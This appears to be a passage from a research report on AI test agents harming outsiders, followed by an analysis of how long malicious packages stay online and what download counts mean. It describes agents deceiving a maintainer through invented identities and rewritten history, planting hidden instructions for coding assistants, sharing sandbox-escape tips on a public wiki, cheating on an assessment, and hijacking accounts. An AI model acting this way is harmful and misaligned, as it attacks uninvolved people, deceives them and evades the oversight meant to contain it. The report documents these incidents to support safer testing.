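After Demir exposed the code, the agent edited its earlier posts and rewrote its change history. It presented the malicious part as left over from private testing, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. A maintainer who arrived late would have found an apologetic contributor, a clean-looking change and a satisfied user. Demir's warning was still in the public thread, because the agent could dispute it but had no way to delete it.

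Demir had probably recognised the attack before AISI knew of it, because the agent went on arguing with him at some length, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its own alert on the morning of 28 July. That alert came from general security monitoring, which had detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network, rather than from anyone reading what the agent was doing. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so the earliest went undetected for up to three days.

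### What the agents left on GitHub

The pull request drew most of the attention, but other runs also left material on GitHub, and some of it had effects before anyone removed it. One run put malicious Python package information into repositories processed by Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks whether a project's packages are up to date. Code from that run executed in at least 53 GitHub-operated containers. AISI found no sign that the code escaped from any of them or compromised GitHub's own systems.

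The same run exposed an access token, a credential for its GitHub account, on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token and took over the account. AISI had isolated the runs from one another, but they were connected through GitHub because all of them could read it. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that some of the later agents thought the account's owner was a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised it as another copy of themselves. One agent wrote a file of ground rules for everyone using the account. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

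The table sets out what the agents left and what came of it.

| Artefact | What happened to it | What remains to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious pull request | Demir tested it, and the maintainer closed it | Nothing in the program itself |
| Two invented identities | They disputed Demir's warning, and GitHub suspended them | Any false belief that readers of the thread still hold |
| Five file transfers | AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them | Depends on whether someone opened a malicious file |
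| Hidden instructions for coding assistants | Demir found them while investigating | Nothing, unless an assistant had already followed them |
| Malicious package information | It ran in at least 53 GitHub containers | Nothing, if GitHub discarded the containers |
| Exposed account token | Other agents took over the account | Nothing, once GitHub had closed the account |

In August, AISI wrote that it had found no evidence of real-world harm. By October, AISI (2026) stated that the incident had caused none. This is fair if harm means a compromised computer or stolen data, though there is some doubt about the two malicious file transfers. It leaves out the hours that Demir, the maintainer and GitHub's staff spent, and the experience of being deceived. Under the classes used here, those harms are irreversible but small.

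Someone with time to spare happened to read the pull request closely, which prevented damage to the program. The maintainer refused the code once warned. He might have caught it alone, but nobody can tell what he would have done if the only comment had come from the invented engineer. Whether a maintainer's review catches harmful code depends on who is looking that week and how persuasive the contributor is, and an agent can post supportive comments from as many accounts as it can open.

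An error in the prompt also pushed the agents towards outsiders in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. It prohibited the intended way into the simulated network, so the agent could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI accepts that near-impossible tasks may encourage models to break rules, but notes that agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. A correct prompt would probably have made the attack less likely without ruling it out.

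### How readily models repeat the attack

An alert volunteer may be enough protection if such attempts are rare, so AISI tried to find out how easily the behaviour recurs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the situation in which no action could reach the internet.

When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a compaction summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious pull request and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns. In separate trials, they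 asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. "Continuing" covers both preparing and attempting an attack, so not every trial would have shown the maintainer anything new. Even so, a model's correct answer to a question about harm is poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

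Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between how they answered and how they acted, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers sorted by type and counted the faulty reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Others were that the maintainer mentioned using AI tools (83%), invited contributions (49%) or approved their own changes within minutes (45%), and that the project had only a few downloads (43%). All of these are normal in a one-person hobby project. The researchers found no clearly faulty reason for thinking the maintainer was real.

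This evidence concerns a single maintainer's page, so it cannot show how models would judge other projects. But if the pattern is general, test agents will most readily mistake the projects with the fewest reviewers for part of their test.

The team then built a broader evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a stated target and tested whether the model targeted an unrelated third party.

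| Developer | Model | Trials in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

These results are not forecasts for ordinary tests. Every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model was already stuck when the trial started. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its trials that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Mythos 5 suspected that someone was testing its alignment in only 2% of trials, while Anthropic's newer models suspected this much more often. The newer models may be safer, or they may have recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could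 not tell which.

When Opus 5 and the other newer Anthropic models held back, their main stated reason was that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In one case, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not obtain an email address or get through GitHub's sign-up checks. Those checks cannot separate honest new users from dishonest ones, but they seem to have prevented some attacks in simulation. A model that is better at getting past them would attack more often even if its intentions were the same, which may partly explain why attack rates rose from older to more capable models at both companies.

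### DseWiki

DseWiki, the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The researchers who uncovered the episode, a group called the Nightingale Collective, published a report and their data on 4 September. Willison drew this timeline from them:

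- On 11 May, agents posted test links on a different wiki.
- On 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- On 2 June a moderator noticed and cleaned up.
- On 16 June the activity exploded, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- On 19 June agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and began making backup copies.
- On 22 June the activity fell to zero.
- On 1 and 2 July there was a last burst of edits on a different topic.

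The agents worked on timed tasks and left one another answers. They also shared advice on getting around the limits on their internet access. Those limits did not stop them from writing to this wiki, which ran on very old software.

Press reports give different totals. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. Nolan's figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the other two, and rounding or a different rule about what counts as a message could explain the small gap between those. About 17,000 is a reasonable working figure.

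The durations differ for a similar reason. Ars Technica's six weeks matches the 40 days between the first and last DseWiki posts, while Nolan's "roughly two months" fits better if the count starts with the test links on 11 May. An agent could choose a new name at any time, so the 3,700 names are not a count of agents.

Whichever of these totals is used, at least 70% of the edits arrived in one week, at a rate of nearly 1,900 a day. The site had previously received about two a year. A moderator working eight hours a day would have had about 15 seconds for each edit.

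The real workload was smaller than this because deleting a page removes all its edits at once. But once agents had noticed the moderator's work, they posted copies and pointed one another to them, so deleting a page could lead to a new one elsewhere. The agents also discussed the moderator, which ordinary spam programs don't usually do, and according to Ars Technica, they discussed impersonating the site's moderators.

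At first, the clean-up seems to have been adequate for the number of edits. Outside the peak week, the agents made only about 4,000 edits in more than four weeks, which a person who checks a site occasionally can handle, though with some annoyance. When the volume rose more than tenfold in mid-June, the volunteer could no longer work fast enough to limit the harm.

OpenAI almost certainly ended the activity. Nolan reports that it stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or systems linked to OpenAI addresses. The researchers took this to mean that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the episode. If the researchers are right, OpenAI took about 29 days to notice the activity, while a volunteer had noticed it in nine. The burst of edits in July suggests that whatever OpenAI did in June did not close the route for every agent.

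Most of this harm was reversible, though undoing some of it took the moderator's time. A dormant wiki has few readers to mislead, and its pages can be restored to their earlier state. The researchers rebuilt the deleted messages from the wiki's edit history. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI objects to calling the activity hacking. The label makes little difference to the wiki's moderator, because a permitted edit takes as long to remove as a forbidden one.

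### The sites found later

DseWiki came to light partly because the agents had posted so much there. Smaller traces are harder to notice. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding other sites after the first report. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had found at least 12 more by 9 September. On one of these, a high-school teacher's wiki about chemistry, agents made nearly 30 changes from May to July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

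Thirty edits are a small burden, even for one teacher. However, nobody publicly connected them with OpenAI until outside researchers investigated, at least two months after agents began making them. The researchers also found agent activity from before and after the period covered by their first report. Any count of affected sites is therefore a minimum, and it tends to miss sites where an agent wrote only a few lines.

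In one of the new findings, requests that agents made to read a web page were themselves published. The agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left in public, and used them to get data from an FBI website of crime statistics. The data was public, and the agents did not break into any private database. But they also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and the university published a log of the requests it received. The log included the agents' queries and one person's access key, and anyone could open it.

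A tester would probably classify such requests as harmless reading, but the requests published a credential because the log was public. The owner can reverse the harm by replacing the key, but this puts the burden on a stranger and requires someone to tell the owner. A tester who searched only for edits, uploads and new accounts would have missed the leak.

Other platforms were also involved. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI notice of 11 September about RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, and a report by the research organisation Transluce on early agent activity and attempted hacking found on the website urlquery.net.

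### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got much further into Hugging Face than any agent got into GitHub or DseWiki, but they appear to have changed little that the public could see. They took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of Hugging Face's report.

If an intruder altered a popular model on Hugging Face, everyone who downloaded it afterwards could receive the altered copy, much as with a malicious package. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents, Trust Abuse, and Breaches Define Cybersecurity News* (2026), Hugging Face said that the agents had not modified any public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts), and that its software supply chain was uncompromised. The agents did steal credentials and direct their operation through public online services.

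Hugging Face is best placed to know what changed because it holds the original files and the logs. Its statement covers material that was already public. An assurance that existing files are intact does not rule out that an intruder created something new, such as an account or a dataset.

For their outside review, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They studied how the agents behaved and coordinated, mostly from 7 July onwards. Because the review mainly covers a week of agent behaviour seen from OpenAI's side, it is a poor basis for an inventory of everything left on other companies' platforms.

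The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity assessment, and they probably left the public files alone because altering other people's models would not have helped them get the answers. According to noze, they held a shared credential with full administrator rights over a group of Hugging Face's machines. Those rights may not have extended to the public collections. If they did, the platform's users were protected by the agents' choice of goal, which testers cannot rely on to prevent harm.

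Hugging Face could still repair damage in ways the other victims could not. A company that runs a platform can compare files with known copies, replace its credentials and close accounts, and it has paid staff to do so. GitHub used similar powers in the AISI incident to suspend the false identities. DseWiki's moderator could delete pages but had no way to switch off the agents writing them. Hugging Face used its powers after the intrusion, though, and could not take back anything the agents had already copied.

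### The work left to volunteers

AISI reviewed 212,840 messages from its 122 runs after the incident, using automated scanning and expert analysis. Its paid staff had the full record, while Demir, the two developers and the DseWiki moderator worked unpaid and saw only what the agents had made public.

No one appears to have recorded how many hours people spent responding, but the number of edits allows a rough estimate for DseWiki. Cleaning up 17,000 edits would take one person 47 hours at ten seconds each, or 283 hours (about seven working weeks) at a minute each. Deleting whole pages would reduce the total, perhaps by a lot, and looking for hidden copies would increase it. At AISI, the agents' pull request took time from at least two people, and both developers received messages that they would have had to treat as possible attacks once they knew the sender's identity was false.

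Other people's research has burdened maintainers before. According to the security company Sophos, someone using the name Remind Supply Chain Risks uploaded about 4,000 fake packages to PyPI in March 2021 that reported back to a server, presumably to collect statistics for what the person regarded as an experiment.

A closer precedent for the AISI incident involves the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used invented names to send the kernel's maintainers a handful of deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to see whether reviewers would notice the flaws. The reviewers caught or ignored the patches, so none entered the kernel.

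The greater harm came in April 2021, when the maintainers lost confidence in the university. A senior maintainer stopped accepting its contributions, and kernel developers had to recheck its earlier ones, including hundreds made in good faith, because they could no longer assume that the contributors were honest. According to the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, they re-reviewed 435 patches. The great majority were sound, and 39 needed fixing. At 15 minutes per patch, probably too little for kernel code, the work would have taken about 109 hours.

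The AISI agent caused no re-review on that scale, mainly because its accounts were a few days old at most and the maintainer had only one suspicious pull request to consider. If an agent had instead made dozens of useful contributions over several weeks before submitting a malicious one, the maintainer would have had to recheck all of them, including any code that others had since built on, even if they were all sound.

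Invented identities make it harder to find everything an agent changed. The kernel developers could search for every patch from a university address, but a maintainer who has dealt with a test agent doesn't know which other accounts it used. The tester can get those from its logs. The most useful thing a tester can send the people affected is a complete list of the accounts, changes and messages its agents created, so that they need to check only those.

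## How long harmful packages stay available

A malicious package can reach more machines the longer people can install it. PyPI removed the test agent's package in less than an hour. Researchers who studied packages from human attackers found some that had stayed up for years.

### Dwell time and its parts

Dwell time is the time from the publication of a harmful package to its removal. It has two parts:

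dwell time = time to discovery + time to removal

Time to discovery runs from publication until someone reports the package or a scanner flags it. Time to removal runs from discovery until the registry deletes the package or blocks its installation. The residual period runs from discovery to the last download, which can come after removal if a mirror still has a copy.

Suppose an attacker publishes a package on a Monday. A user reports it on Wednesday, the registry removes it on Thursday, and the last download from a mirror is on the following Wednesday. The time to discovery is two days and the time from discovery to removal is one day, so the dwell time is three days. The residual period, from removal to the last download, is six days.

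GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each new package before anyone could install it, which usually takes about five minutes and sometimes 15 or more. A package that npm blocks during the scan has no dwell time and will not appear in later statistics. The average dwell time on npm could therefore rise even as the registry becomes safer, because it would include only packages that got past the scan.

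The end of the dwell time can also be unclear. Developers who use the Go programming language usually get packages through a public proxy, which keeps its own copies of code from sites such as GitHub. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a campaign of malicious Go packages and found that at least 99.4% of those that had disappeared from GitHub were still available through the proxy. Measuring dwell time only until the code was removed from GitHub would have greatly understated how long people could install it.

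### Two earlier studies

The best-known figures come from *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020). The paper identified 469 malicious packages from advisories and research blogs, but the registries had already deleted most of them. It recovered the code of 174 from old mirrors, internet archives and research collections. Attackers had published those 174 between November 2015 and November 2019, mostly on npm and the rest on PyPI and RubyGems.

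For each package, Ohm and colleagues compared the upload date with the date of the advisory that identified it as malicious. The mean gap was 209 days and the median was 67. The longest was 1,216 days, for an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over.

These figures give the time until a package was publicly reported, which may differ from how long it stayed available because a registry can remove a package before or after an advisory appears. The sample also favours packages that stayed available longer. Ohm and colleagues recovered only 29% of the npm packages they had identified, and a package that npm deleted within hours was less likely to have left a copy.

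The 174 cases were also not independent, since 157 of them belonged to groups that shared code or depended on one another. In one group, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI in December 2018, and nobody noticed it for almost a year. A second package, which depended on the first, appeared in November 2019. PyPI deleted both 13 days later, so one discovery produced dwell times of 366 and 13 days.

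Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, examined what happened to 861 malicious PyPI packages after discovery, using download records from Google Cloud and discovery dates from a public database. For 622 of the packages, which the paper reports as 72.34%, the residual period was longer than the time to discovery. The paper calls this a long residual period.

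The 72% figure compares two periods in the life of the same package, so a package discovered after one hour and last downloaded three hours later would count towards it. In absolute terms, the residual period exceeded two months for 40% of the packages, while the time to discovery exceeded two months for 28%. Two packages had residual periods of about 1,500 days.

The residual period depends only on the date of the last download, so one researcher fetching an old copy can add years to it. However, 31% of the packages were downloaded more than 100 times after discovery, which is too many to dismiss as stray requests.

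### Removal times in 2025 and 2026

PyPI now responds much faster. PyPI (2024) shows that, for packages users reported that year, the total time that packages stayed available fell from months and days to hours and minutes. The longest delay between a report and a removal was just over four days, across the 4 July holiday weekend.

Most of the remaining delay is probably spent waiting for a person. According to the security company Socket, PyPI had resolved more than 90% of issues within 24 hours since August 2023, and over 95% of those took less than a minute to handle. In December 2024, PyPI said that it had one full-time security employee and that asking volunteers for extra hours was not sustainable (PyPI, 2024). Test agents work through weekends and holidays, and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test began on a Saturday.

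In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. These figures don't include the time a package was available before anyone reported it. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. If PyPI removed it within an hour of the first report, that would count as a fast response even though the package had been available for more than three and a half years.

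PyPI has published how long it took to report and quarantine two popular packages that attackers hijacked in early 2026. For LiteLLM, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. For Telnyx, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later. The Telnyx quarantine was automatic but still took longer than LiteLLM's, perhaps because the system needed several reports before it acted.

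Sources disagree about how long even the well-known LiteLLM attack lasted. The compliance company Secureframe says LiteLLM's own incident report put the exposure at roughly 40 minutes, while PyPI gives a total of 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine.

GitHub has published less about typical response times on npm. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that npm received over 30,000 packages a day, that it scanned every version, and that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code. A person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* claims that removal usually takes from six minutes to six weeks, and that thousands of packages that researchers have reported are still on npm. It offers no data for either claim.

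Removal times are public for some of the large npm attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions of chalk, debug and related packages were live for about two hours in September 2025. Datadog Security Labs reports that the compromised packages in the s1ngularity attack, a few weeks earlier, were live for around four hours. Google found that npm removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours in March 2026. Datadog says the axios versions were discovered roughly three hours after release, so nearly all the time they were available passed before anyone discovered them.

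It is harder to measure how long packages stayed available in the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025, because the attack spread from package to package. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes an "immediate removal" of more than 500 packages, but this does not establish how long each one had been available.

The shortest of these exposures came from an attack through the marketplace for VS Code, a widely used code editor, rather than through a package registry. Patch Day Alert, a security newsletter, reports that the 2026 exposure lasted 18 minutes and ended with someone copying 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories.

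| Case | What the time covers | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 174 packages on three registries, 2015–2019 | Publication to public report | Mean 209 days, median 67, longest 1,216 | Ohm and colleagues |
| 861 PyPI packages | Discovery to last download | Over two months for 40% | Guo and colleagues |
| More than 2,000 reports to PyPI, 2025 | Report to response | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24, longest 4 days | PyPI |
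| Credential stealer on PyPI | Publication to discovery | March 2021 to November 2024 | Toda and Mori |
| s1ngularity, npm, 2025 | Time live | About 4 hours | Datadog Security Labs |
| chalk and debug, npm, September 2025 | Publication to removal | About 2 hours | GitHub |
| axios, npm, March 2026 | Publication to removal | Under 3 hours | Google |
| LiteLLM, PyPI, 2026 | Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
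| Telnyx, PyPI, 2026 | Upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| VS Code marketplace, 2026 | Time live | 18 minutes | Patch Day Alert |

The rows for single attacks mostly cover popular software, where many users can notice a problem. PyPI says that most of the malware it receives comes as new packages, as the test agent's package did. A new package has no users to report it, so scanners have to find it.

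Even among well-known attacks, a minority last much longer than the rest. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 that shows a similar pattern, and warns that some attackers leave malicious code dormant for longer.

### Why the long tail matters

In the sample that Ohm and colleagues collected, half of the packages were publicly reported within 67 days. The mean was 209 days, so the other half must have averaged at least 351 days. The mean is much higher than the median because it depends on how long the slowest packages lasted, which doesn't affect the median. The distribution is long-tailed, with a minority of packages accounting for most of the total time.

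Many similar packages can also distort the median time online. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* counts 394,877 new malicious packages in three months, nearly 89% of the year's total, and attributes the surge largely to a single automated campaign. If the registry had deleted that campaign's packages within a day, the year's median would have been under a day, even if every other package had stayed up for months.

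The median is the right figure for estimating how long one harmful package will probably stay available, and the mean is the right figure for the total exposure from many packages. An upper bound depends on the tail of the distribution because it has to cover the package that stays available longest.

In 2025, PyPI took more than four hours to act on about a third of reports of harmful packages, and more than 24 hours on 8%. If agents under test published ten such packages, each was reported, and the delays were independent, there would be a 57% chance that PyPI took more than 24 hours to act on at least one of the reports.

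Those figures cover only the time after a package is reported, and the time before discovery has no known maximum. Guo and colleagues found a package that had gone undiscovered for five years. Testers therefore can't rely on the registry to limit how long a harmful package stays available, and have to find and report it themselves.

A harmful package that stays available longer does not always do more harm. The credential stealer that Toda and Mori mention had 37,100 downloads over about 44 months, or roughly 28 a day. A hijacked popular package can reach far more machines in an hour. Still, a single installation on the wrong machine can cause irreversible harm, and each extra day of availability makes such an installation more likely.

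### Packages that nobody has found

Every figure above leaves out the packages that nobody has discovered. Suppose attackers publish ten malicious packages. The registry removes eight after one day and another after 30 days. The tenth is still available and undetected a year later.

| | Nine discovered packages | All ten packages after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median dwell time | 1 day | 1 day |
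| Mean dwell time | 4.2 days | At least 40.3 days |
| Longest dwell time | 30 days | At least 365 days |

A researcher would see only the first column. Its median is right, but its mean is too low by a factor of almost ten, and its longest dwell time by a factor of at least 12. These two figures matter most for a bound. Statisticians have methods for cases that are still open when a study ends, but those methods work only if the researcher knows the cases exist.

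The same problem makes recent years look better than they were, because packages from 2025 that take three years to discover are not yet in the data. This accounts for part of the apparent fall in dwell time since Ohm and colleagues' study. Another part comes from comparing the time to an advisory with the time after a report. The improvement is still probably real, because PyPI's chart for 2024 included the time before each report and also showed a steep decline.

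Nobody knows how many malicious packages remain undiscovered, but researchers keep finding more. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detector that found 219 new malicious packages on PyPI, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about one in 1,000 packages. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 among 64,348 packages, about one in 570. Both rates exclude any malicious packages the detectors missed, and they come from different periods and different detectors.

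Searches for the same campaign can also produce very different lists. Bae and Yagemann found 2,113 malicious repositories by searching GitHub and 2,289 malicious package versions by scanning what had reached Go's proxy. Only 390 matched, so the GitHub search alone would have missed about 83% of what the scan found.

*An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) compared ten collections of malicious packages and found that 80% of the packages appeared in only one. This low overlap suggests that many other malicious packages appear in none of them. However, the overlap could be low even if few packages were missed, because a security company has little reason to report a package that a competitor has already had removed.

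Official counts also differ. GitHub's advisory database added more than 6,500 notices of npm malware in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day, while GitHub wrote of hundreds of malicious packages a day. One notice may cover several versions, and GitHub may not publish a notice for every package it deletes. But dwell times calculated from the notices alone could be based on less than a tenth of the cases.

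The samples are also biased in the other direction, because they miss some packages that were removed quickly. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) identified 10,404 malicious packages on npm and 1,235 on PyPI over 18 months by monitoring mirrors, so it could not include packages that the registry deleted before a mirror copied them. Ohm and colleagues' sample has the same weakness, so their median of 67 days was probably too high even for its time.

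Publishers sometimes remove malicious packages themselves. Xygeni's *Risky Business* traces eight malicious npm packages that their publisher withdrew. The first four stayed up for an average of eight and a half hours and the last four for 33 minutes. Xygeni could examine the campaign only because the publisher had left a ninth package in place. A registry's response statistics would miss such cases unless someone had filed a report first.

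The true range of dwell times is therefore probably wider than the published one at both ends. The published figures overstate the typical dwell time because they miss short-lived packages, and they understate the longest because some packages haven't been discovered.

### Whether the figures apply to agents

Only one case of a test agent publishing a harmful package to a public registry is well documented, so there is no usable sample of how long such packages stay available. Packages from human attackers are the best available substitute, and they are comparable in some ways. Guo and colleagues found that malicious PyPI packages contained only two Python files on average, and that malicious code made up more than half of the code in 52% of them. A crude package from an agent would look much like these and would probably be removed within hours, as most malicious packages now are.

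Agents may differ more from human attackers in their persistence. Human attackers also come back after a removal. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* describes attackers repeatedly renaming and re-releasing a package, and gives the example of one group that published 15 npm packages in 11 days. But most groups of packages with similar code were active for only several days, perhaps because the attackers gave up or moved on. The agent on PyPI was preparing a second package when its session ran out, and there is no evidence that it would have given up.

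If an agent republishes after every removal, the dwell time of each package matters less than the time from the first publication to the last removal. Suppose an agent keeps a malicious package available throughout a 34-hour run, and someone reports the last one just as the run ends. If PyPI then takes four days to remove it, its longest response in 2025, the exposure lasts 130 hours, even if each earlier package was available for only an hour.

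Unlike someone investigating a human attacker, the tester has logs of everything the agent published. A tester who reads these logs during the run can report a harmful package within minutes of its publication.

Scanners offer little protection if an agent's package contains no malware. For example, a malware scanner would find nothing to flag in a package that held only messages to other agents, like those OpenAI's agents left in an internal package service. The package could stay on a public registry for years, where other agents could read the messages and act on them.

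## What download counts say about harm

People usually use download counts to measure how many machines a malicious package reached. In March 2026, machines downloaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects software to language models, more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. The test agent's package ran on 15 systems in under an hour. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts files that a server sent and the second counts systems that executed the code.

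### Downloads, installs, executions and organisations

A download is one file leaving the registry. PyPI logs each download with the time, the project, the version and the name of the requesting program, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. An install happens when an installer unpacks the file for use, and an execution happens when the package's code runs. PyPI can count downloads, but not installs, executions or the number of distinct organisations on whose machines the code ran.

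The four numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a package runs its code once on every machine, physical or virtual, that installs it or receives a product containing it.

| Who fetches the package | Downloads | Installs | Executions | Organisations where it ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mirror that copies all seven files of a release | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A security company that installs it in three sandboxes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
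| A company whose build server starts 50 fresh machines a day | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| The same company with a cache | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| A vendor that builds it into a product for 40 customers | 1 | 1 | 41 | 41 |

Mirrors inflate download counts but not counts of installs or executions. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download figures, a mirror regularly fetches every package and version it doesn't yet have, so a package's downloads jump on the day of a new release. Scanners can inflate all three counts. A scanner may also be a victim itself, like the one that leaked its credentials to the test agent.

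Caches make download counts understate installs, because an install from a stored copy doesn't add to the registry's count. Ordinary computers keep such copies too. After the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* told users to search their installers' caches for a leftover malicious file.

Downloads from automated builds are the hardest to correct for. Many companies rebuild and test their software whenever a programmer changes it, and each build may install every package again. Analysts can filter out mirrors by the name of the program that made the request. A separate commercial service, also called PyPI Stats, warns that this doesn't work for most automated builds, because they use pip or uv, the same installers that people use.

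### Downloads of packages that nobody wants

Most available figures for automated downloads on PyPI come from maintainers who examined their own packages, so they give only a rough idea of the usual number.

One maintainer reported in *pypi download counts seem unrealistic*, a Stack Overflow thread that goes back to at least 2013, that a package had 14,335 downloads in total but only 146 after excluding the most obvious mirror programs. Automated copying accounted for about 99% of the total. Another maintainer, in *What I learned about PyPi from maintaining an Open-Source Package*, found 39 downloads through pip in a month and attributed the rest to mirrors and probably bots.

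If Hakan has correctly identified the test agent's package, it was downloaded through pip roughly 19 times on its first day. An unknown package probably gets a few dozen downloads through ordinary installers early on, and hundreds or thousands over its lifetime when mirrors are included. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which fits this pattern.

Much larger counts can also be hard to interpret. In *Package in PyPI suddenly getting huge increase in downloads* (2023), a maintainer whose package usually had 20 to 40 downloads a day reported 273, 1,591 and 5,402 on three consecutive days. Nearly all came from Windows computers. The maintainer suspected a bug and asked how to trace it.

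Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks* reports that an npm package already confirmed as malicious still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Aikido attributes these downloads to developers who followed AI recommendations or outdated instructions, or whose other software depended on the package. But automated systems could produce that many on their own, so a few hundred downloads are weak evidence that a package reached anyone.

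### Three experiments with harmless packages

Researchers can learn more by publishing a harmless package that sends data back when it runs. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes how Nikolai Tschacher did this for a thesis. He uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, RubyGems and npm under misspelled or otherwise mistaken names. Each one sent basic information about the machine to his server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package.

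The packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 distinct hosts between November 2015 and January 2016, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Edge describes the hosts as IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and gives 15,221 for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. These add up to 88 more than the total, presumably because some addresses installed packages from more than one registry.

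Counting IP addresses is a poor way to count machines or organisations. An office can share one address, while a build in a rented data centre may use a new one each time it runs. About a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a named host belonged to Amazon's cloud service. His count also leaves out any machine that ran the code but couldn't connect to his server.

On average, each name reached about 86 addresses, and each address ran the packages 2.6 times. The repeats happened even though every package printed a warning, which suggests that automated builds caused many of them. Tschacher also recorded whether the installer had administrator rights, which download counts don't show. A package that runs with these rights can change the whole machine, so it can do far more damage than one that runs without them. Edge puts the share with these rights at 43%, and Help Net Security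 puts it at around 50% of confirmed installations.

In 2021, Alex Birsan reported the number of vulnerable organisations rather than the number of downloads. He had published packages under names that companies used for their own internal software. According to SecurityWeek, more than 35 organisations proved vulnerable, most of them with over 1,000 employees. They included Apple, Microsoft, Netflix and Uber. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* points out that the companies received the packages automatically, so nobody had to mistype a name.

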